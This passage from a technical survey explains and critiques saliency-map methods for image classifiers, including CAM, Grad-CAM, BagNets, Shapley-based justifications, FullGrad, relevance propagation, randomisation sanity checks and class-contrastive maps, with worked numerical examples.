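Limiting each cell of a BagNet's feature map to a patch of the image lowers accuracy by roughly 5 percentage points when the patches are 33 pixels wide, and by 12 when they are 17 pixels wide. The larger patches are about the size of the squares in a ResNet's heat map. BagNets are also slower than ResNet-50, processing about 155 images per second compared with 570, because they reduce the resolution less.

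BagNet-17 performs about as well as AlexNet, although its receptive field is 17 pixels wide and AlexNet's is 195. This is surprising because Araujo and colleagues found that accuracy rises with receptive field size across well-known networks, and conjectured that a large field is necessary for high accuracy.

The maps can also show specifically what a network has learned. BagNets often recognised a tench by fingers against a greenish background, since people who catch one tend to hold it up for the camera. A BagNet classified one picture of a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple, and the patches with the most evidence for "apple" showed the rounded green edges of sliced cucumber. On an ordinary ResNet, a hot spot over the cucumber would not rule out that the cell was responding to something else in the picture.

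Locality also limits what the network can recognise. A BagNet adds up evidence without regard to its arrangement, so five separate wheels would count more towards "bicycle" than a complete bicycle would.

Brendel and Bethge tested how much ordinary networks rely on local features by replacing patches of an image with their average colour, first one at a time and then all together. If a network treats distant patches independently, the changes in the class score from replacing each patch alone add up to the change from replacing them all. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for patches more than 30 pixels apart, but less true of deeper and more accurate networks.

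This experiment also bears on heat maps, though it was not designed to. In a ResNet with a CAM head, the head only adds up the cells' contributions, so two distant patches can interact only within a cell that depends on both. The measured interactions are therefore evidence that cells in deep ResNets combine information from well beyond their own squares, which the pictures from Zhang and Günther could only suggest.

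A BagNet's map may help explain a more accurate ResNet, but the BagNet's guarantee applies only to the BagNet itself. Brendel and Bethge masked the 100 patches of 8 by 8 pixels that a map ranked highest, about an eighth of the image, and measured the probability that ResNet-50 still gave to its leading class. The average probability fell to 0.26 with BagNet-17's map and to 0.38 with the best of four methods that used ResNet-50's own gradients or activations. The comparison did not include CAM or Grad-CAM. The two networks evidently rely on many of the same regions, but the BagNet's map would miss anything that ResNet-50 does with the relations between distant parts.

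### A network with aligned feature maps

Farvardin and Chapman (2026), in *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, redesign the network so that a user can read the feature maps directly. Their Feature-Align CNN keeps each channel tied to one class from the first layer to the last.

The network's head has no learned weights. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the network has 600 channels and assigns six to each class. A class's score is the average of all cells in its six maps. This amounts to a CAM head with a weight of 1/6 for the class's own channels and 0 for all others, so averaging the six maps gives the Grad-CAM map for the class without gradients.

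To keep the channels aligned through the earlier layers, Farvardin and Chapman limit how much each block can change them. Layer L computes

X_L = ReLU((1 − 1/L) · X_{L−1} + (1/L) · tanh(F(X_{L−1}))),

where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. At layer 10, a value of 0.5 first shrinks to 0.45, and the block can then move it by at most 0.1, to somewhere between 0.35 and 0.55. In an ordinary residual block, F(x) can be large enough to swamp the input. Farvardin and Chapman prove that, after a suitable rescaling, no value in their 24-layer network changes by more than 1/24 from one layer to the next.

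The loss in accuracy is small. The network classified 81.8% of the ImageNet-100 validation images correctly. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 reached 77.7% and 76.8% with the same simple training procedure, and 83.4% and 83.0% with the usual, more elaborate one.

However, this guarantee applies to channels and depth, not location. Twenty-four steps of 1/24 add up to the whole range from 0 to 1, so the last map need not resemble the early ones. In a picture of a stork, the early maps for "stork" responded to the grass behind the bird, and the network suppressed that response only after the ninth layer. The design also does not restrict the receptive fields, so when a user enlarges a map over the image, a cell's value may depend on pixels outside its own square, even though the map belongs to a known class.

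## Whether one heat map can represent a deep non-linear computation

A ResNet with a CAM head does nearly all of its non-linear computation before the last feature maps. After them it only averages, multiplies and adds, and CAM divides that sum exactly among the locations in those maps. Researchers disagree about how much this explains. Draelos and Carin treat the map as a correct measure of how much each location in the last feature maps added to the class score. Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, object that Grad-CAM relies on the last convolutional layer and may therefore obscure what the earlier layers contributed. Both can be right, since a map can give each location's exact contribution to the score without showing how the earlier layers computed the features there.

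### Cells that work only together and cells that can replace each other

Suppose a left cell has value a and a right cell has value b, both equal to 1. The score ReLU(a + b − 1) drops to 0 if either cell is set to 0, while the score 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) stays at 1 unless both are set to 0.

| Quantity | ReLU(a + b − 1) | 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) |
|---|---|---|
| Score with both cells | 1 | 1 |
| Score with either cell alone | 0 | 1 |
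| Score with neither cell | 0 | 0 |
| Slope with respect to each cell | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient times activation, for each cell | 1 | 0 |

For the score that needs both cells, gradient times activation assigns 1 to each cell, so the map adds up to 2 although the score is 1. Each value equals the drop in the score from removing that cell alone. The total is too high because it counts the same drop twice.

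The score that needs only one cell gives the same blank map as the earlier example with a switched-off ReLU. Its credits also match the effect of removing one cell, but they don't include the loss from removing both. A viewer can't distinguish this blank map from the map of a class with no evidence. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM fail in the same way here because the two slopes are equal, so averaging them loses nothing.

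A CAM head can't produce either score, because it has no ReLU. The interactions occur in the layers before the last feature map, which CAM does not examine. Suppose one channel has the value ReLU(p + q − 1) at the left cell and 0 at the right cell, where p = 1 if there is a bicycle wheel on the left of the picture and q = 1 if there is a frame on the right. When both are present, the channel averages 0.5, so with a weight of 2 for "bicycle" the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. CAM correctly credits the left cell with contributing 1 and the right cell with contributing 0. Yet covering the frame would reduce the score to 0, even though the map shows nothing there.

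A cell can combine the wheel and the frame in this way because its receptive field extends far beyond its own square. Brendel and Bethge's measurements suggest that deep classifiers do this, but they don't indicate how often it changes what a heat map appears to show.

### The defence from Shapley values

The best recent argument for CAM comes from game theory. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides a payoff among players who earned it together. It imagines the players joining one at a time, records how much each adds on joining, and averages over every possible order. No other rule meets all four of these conditions:

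- A player who never adds anything gets nothing.
- Two players who always add the same amount get equal shares.
- The shares add up to the payoff with everyone present minus the payoff with no one.
- If the payoff is the sum of two others, each player's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

*Shap-CAM* (2022) treats each cell of the last convolutional layer as a player and the network's confidence in a class as the payoff. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* uses the same kind of game to justify the existing methods. With a CAM head and the class score as the payoff, a cell adds the same amount whichever other cells are present, so its Shapley value equals its contribution. CAM therefore gives the exact values without testing any of the roughly 563 trillion subsets of cells in a 7 by 7 grid. Its map is the only one that meets the four conditions for this choice of players and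 payoff.

For other heads, the paper replaces the score with a linear approximation based on the gradients at the current image. The Shapley values of this approximation are HiResCAM's values, and averaging the gradients within each channel gives Grad-CAM. For both of the small scores, the approximation's Shapley values differ from the exact ones. When both cells are necessary, the first to join adds 0 and the second adds 1, so each has an exact Shapley value of 0.5. When either is enough, the first adds 1 and the second adds 0, so each value is again 0.5. HiResCAM gives each cell 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

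The third condition requires a total of 1 in both cases, but HiResCAM's totals are 2 and 0. They satisfy the condition only for the approximation, which gives a grid with no active cells a score of −1 or 1 instead of its true score of 0.

Exact Shapley values would correct the totals but still produce the same map for both scores, even though removing one cell destroys the first score and leaves the second unchanged. *Shap-CAM* takes interactions into account, which it presents as an advantage, but averaging over the orders in which cells are added hides whether a score requires both cells or either one alone.

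The Shapley values also depend on the choice of players. In the bicycle example, the two cells of the last feature map have Shapley values of 1 and 0. If the players are the wheel and the frame instead, each gets 0.5. The network and the rule are the same, but the first game starts after the network has combined the evidence. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* acknowledges that its method explains only the layers between the chosen layer and the output, and describes this as a way to make the problem more manageable.

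The same paper tested Grad-CAM and its own method, ShapleyCAM, which adds a correction for curvature, on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. For both methods, the payoff was the class score plus the logarithm of the class probability, because maps based on the class score alone can highlight other classes, while maps based on the probability alone fade when the network is almost certain. The main measure, ADCC, combines how much confidence remains after masking the image with the map, how similar the map is when recomputed on the masked image, and how little of the image the map highlights. For maps taken just before pooling in ResNet-50, ShapleyCAM scored 78.77 and Grad-CAM 78.64, so the correction made almost no difference.

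Swin-B, a vision transformer that ends in average pooling and a linear layer, provides a better test of the straight-line approximation. The steps after the layer just before pooling are all linear, but those after the start of the last block include attention and other non-linear steps. The table gives ADCC scores, where higher is better.

| Method | Just before pooling | Start of the last block |
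|---|---|---|
| Random channel weights | 46.99 | 48.24 |
| Grad-CAM | 76.05 | 27.44 |
| ShapleyCAM | 76.12 | 48.44 |

At a layer less than one block earlier, Grad-CAM's weights did worse than random ones. The same was true on the three other sizes of Swin, where ShapleyCAM did no better than random weights. The paper suggests that simple polynomials approximate attention badly. ADCC measures faithfulness imperfectly, but a drop this large makes it hard to treat the approximation as a general justification for Grad-CAM.

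### A limit on every saliency map

A saliency map gives each input one importance value. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) proved in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that two reasonable demands on such a map generally conflict. The proof covers piecewise-linear networks, such as those built from linear layers and ReLUs. As long as no ReLU switches on or off, such a network computes a fixed linear function, w · x + c, where x holds the inputs, w holds the slopes and c is a constant.

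The first requirement, weak dependence, is that the map stays the same for all inputs within one of these linear regions, since the network processes them in the same way. The second, completeness, is that the map and the input together determine the network's output. In a weaker version, they need only determine the difference between that output and the output for a fixed baseline input, such as a black image.

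The proof is that a network with D inputs has D slopes and one constant in each linear region, but the map has only D values. Under the mild assumption that the map changes continuously with the slopes and the constant, different functions must share the same map, so their outputs cannot both be recovered from it. The conflict disappears if the network has no constants or, when the map uses a baseline, if the input and the baseline lie in the same linear region.

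Integrated gradients, which adds up the slopes along a straight path from a baseline to the input, illustrates the consequences of requiring completeness. Srinivas and Fleuret give the example of a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1, and 0 otherwise.

When both inputs are above 1, the slopes are 3 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, so the output is more sensitive to x₁. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns 10 to x₁ and 6 to x₂ at (4, 4), but 2.5 to x₁ and 3.5 to x₂ at (1.5, 1.5). At the second point, x₂ appears more important only because most of the path from the baseline lies in a different linear region.

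This theorem applies to a map over the pixels that is meant to summarise the whole network, but not to CAM at the last layer of a standard ResNet, because the head there is a single linear function of the feature maps.

Srinivas and Fleuret instead credit the network's constants as well as its inputs. The output of a ReLU network equals the sum of its inputs and constants, each multiplied by the slope of the output with respect to it. They call these terms full gradients, which together satisfy both demands. For ReLU(a + b − 1), the cells get 1 each and the constant gets −1, which gives the correct total of 1. For 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), the cells and the inner constant get 0 and the outer constant gets 1.

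The second total is also correct, but it explains little because it attributes the whole score to a constant and leaves out the fact that at least one of the cells had to be active. The full list is far too long for a single picture, because a convolutional layer applies each constant at every position. Batch normalisation adds implicit constants, which Srinivas and Fleuret found were often much larger than the explicit ones, so constants could account for a large share of the score in a ResNet.

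To get one picture, they take the absolute values of the maps, rescale them, enlarge them to the size of the image and add them up. They call the result FullGrad and acknowledge that it no longer satisfies both demands. On a VGG-16 with batch normalisation, blackening the pixels that FullGrad ranked lowest changed the output less than blackening those ranked lowest by Grad-CAM or three other gradient methods. They removed the least important pixels because removing the most important ones often affected the network about as much as removing random pixels, probably because it created artificial edges.

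FullGrad's processing suits some purposes better than others. When the task was to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3 by erasing pixels, a version without absolute values did better because the signs mattered, but it did worse on the usual tests of pixel importance.

### Following relevance through skip connections

Layer-wise relevance propagation addresses the critics' objection more directly by passing the output back through every layer. A ResNet complicates this because the relevance must be divided at each addition between the skip connection and the convolution branch. Otsuki and colleagues divide it in proportion to the absolute values of the two paths' outputs, a method they call ratio-based splitting.

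For example, suppose the skip connection contributes 5 to a cell and the branch contributes −3, so the sum is 2. If the cell's relevance is also 2, the skip connection gets 5/8 of it, or 1.25, and the branch gets 3/8, or 0.75. The shares add up to 2, as the method requires, but the branch gets positive relevance even though it lowered the value by 3. An equal split would also add up to 2, so a correct total doesn't show that the shares are right.

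*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) reports that when the contributions from the two paths differ greatly in size, adding them creates artefacts in the map. Its method therefore rescales both before adding them.

Otsuki and colleagues tested their method on ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet images. They used insertion and deletion tests, tracking the probability of the correct class. Their main score is the insertion score minus the deletion score.

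| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard relevance propagation | 9.5 | 8.3 | 1.1 |
| Score-CAM | 48.8 | 13.3 | 35.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 49.7 | 12.6 | 37.1 |
| Otsuki and colleagues | 56.3 | 1.8 | 54.5 |

Much of the improvement may come from the last step, which rounds the map to eight levels to spread out overly concentrated values. Otsuki and colleagues tested one version with and without rounding, and rounding raised the difference from 37.6 to 51.0. Without it, that version was barely ahead of Grad-CAM. Sending relevance through the plain skip connections, with ratio-based splitting, added only 3.5 points. The advantage in deletion is also hard to interpret, because deleting pixels according to a finely detailed map can scatter the deletions and create the artificial edges that concerned Srinivas and Fleuret.

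Rules that use only positive weights, as this one does, have a deeper problem. Suppose each layer has two units. The first passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while the second passes on 40% and 60%. One layer down, relevance that started in the first unit is split (0.70, 0.30), and relevance from the second is split (0.40, 0.60). After five layers, both splits are about (0.57, 0.43). The map then barely depends on where the relevance started, so it would look the same for two different classes.

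Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) found in *When Explanations Lie* that many backward rules, including Guided Backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation, gave maps that hardly depended on the weights of the later layers. DeepLIFT, which compares activations with those for a reference input, was the exception among the methods they tested.

Skip connections should slow the convergence. If half the relevance in the example bypassed each block unchanged, each block would shrink the gap between the two starting points to 65% of its size instead of 30%. After 16 blocks, the number in ResNet-50, only about 0.1% of the gap would remain. Real blocks have many more units and different shares, so this is only an illustration. Otsuki and colleagues evaluated maps for the correct class, so their results do not show whether another class would have produced the same map.

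One remedy is to subtract the relevance of competing classes, as Relevance-CAM does. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida, 2019) starts the target class with positive relevance and each other class with negative relevance in proportion to its probability. The starting values add up to zero, so the part of the map common to all classes cancels. On VGG-16, ordinary relevance propagation for "zebra" also highlighted other animals and the background, while this method largely isolated the zebras. The method did badly when the target was a minor part of the picture, such as chocolate sauce, because the relevance of the other classes outweighed the target's.

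### Randomised weights

A map that explains a network should change when the network does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back, and comparing the maps before and after. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. Guided Backpropagation's maps changed little when they randomised the later layers, whereas Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that Grad-CAM passes the checks.

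Passing the randomisation test is almost guaranteed on a network with the CAM head, because randomising the last layer replaces the weights that CAM uses. A method can also pass and still make serious errors, because the test can detect maps that don't depend on the network but can't show that a map represents the network's computation correctly. For example, in the VGG that Taimeskhanov and colleagues built with a disconnected strip, Grad-CAM highlighted pixels that could not affect the output.

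Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) found problems with the randomisation test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. Randomising the later layers doesn't change the earlier activations, and channels with large activations will probably still contribute strongly to the new, random output. A correct map should therefore still resemble the original to some extent. They also showed that uninformative, noisy maps can get high scores because any two of them look different, so a method whose maps change more under randomisation is not necessarily better.

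### Networks trained to mislead

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, fine-tuned VGG19, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 with an extra loss term that rewarded misleading maps, such as ones that always highlighted the edge of the image. Grad-CAM's maps changed radically, but the networks lost little accuracy.

This is consistent with the proof that Grad-CAM is exact at the last layer of a ResNet. In the earlier example, class P has the map [[4, 0], [0, 6]] and class Q has [[0, 0], [0, 2]]. Adding a channel that has the value 10 in the top right cell for every image, with a weight of 2 for both classes, changes the maps to [[4, 20], [0, 6]] and [[0, 20], [0, 2]]. Both scores rise by 5, so the probability of P is still 0.88, but the hottest cell in both maps is now the top right, which has no effect on the choice between the classes.

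The new maps are still exact, because the added channel contributes 5 to each score. Subtracting one class's map from the other's would remove that contribution. But in a network with wide receptive fields, fine-tuning can also move useful evidence to different cells, and subtraction would not undo that. An exact map therefore does not protect against someone who controls the training and wants the network to look trustworthy.

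### Maps for competing classes

In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) tested whether a method's map changes when the user asks about a different class. They drew maps for the network's two highest-scoring classes on ImageNet photographs it had classified correctly, then compared the top 5% of pixels in each map. A method passed if the median overlap was significantly below 50%.

Grad-CAM failed on ResNet-50, VGG-19 and ConvNeXt. On DenseNet-201, the result depended on the layer. Grad-CAM passed at the final convolution, which produces only a small part of what the head receives, because each DenseNet layer adds a few channels to those before it. It failed at the normalisation layer that covers all the channels just before pooling.

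Williamson and colleagues interpret the failures as a lack of class sensitivity, but on ResNet-50 there is another explanation. If the software computes the maps from the block's output, each map shows exactly how one class's score divides among the cells, so a large overlap means that the two scores come largely from the same cells. Such overlap is expected between similar dog breeds and does not make either map wrong.

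Their own method, CASE, takes the gradient for the chosen class and removes the component along the average gradient of the three classes the network most often confuses with that class. CASE passed on all four networks. On ResNet-50, removing the pixels CASE ranked highest lowered the network's confidence by 0.141, compared with 0.136 for Grad-CAM, but the difference was not statistically significant.

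A method can pass this test with misleading maps, as in the original example with classes P and Q. P has channel weights of 1 and 3, and Q has weights of 0 and 1. With Q as the only contrast class, CASE reduces P's weights to 1 and 0, and its map for P is [[4, 0], [0, 0]]. With P as the contrast class, CASE's map for Q marks only the bottom right cell. The two maps do not overlap, so CASE gets a perfect result on the test.

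But the exact difference between the two classes' maps is [[4, 0], [0, 4]], so the top left and bottom right cells favour P equally and neither favours Q. CASE discards the bottom right cell's evidence for P and then highlights that cell for Q.
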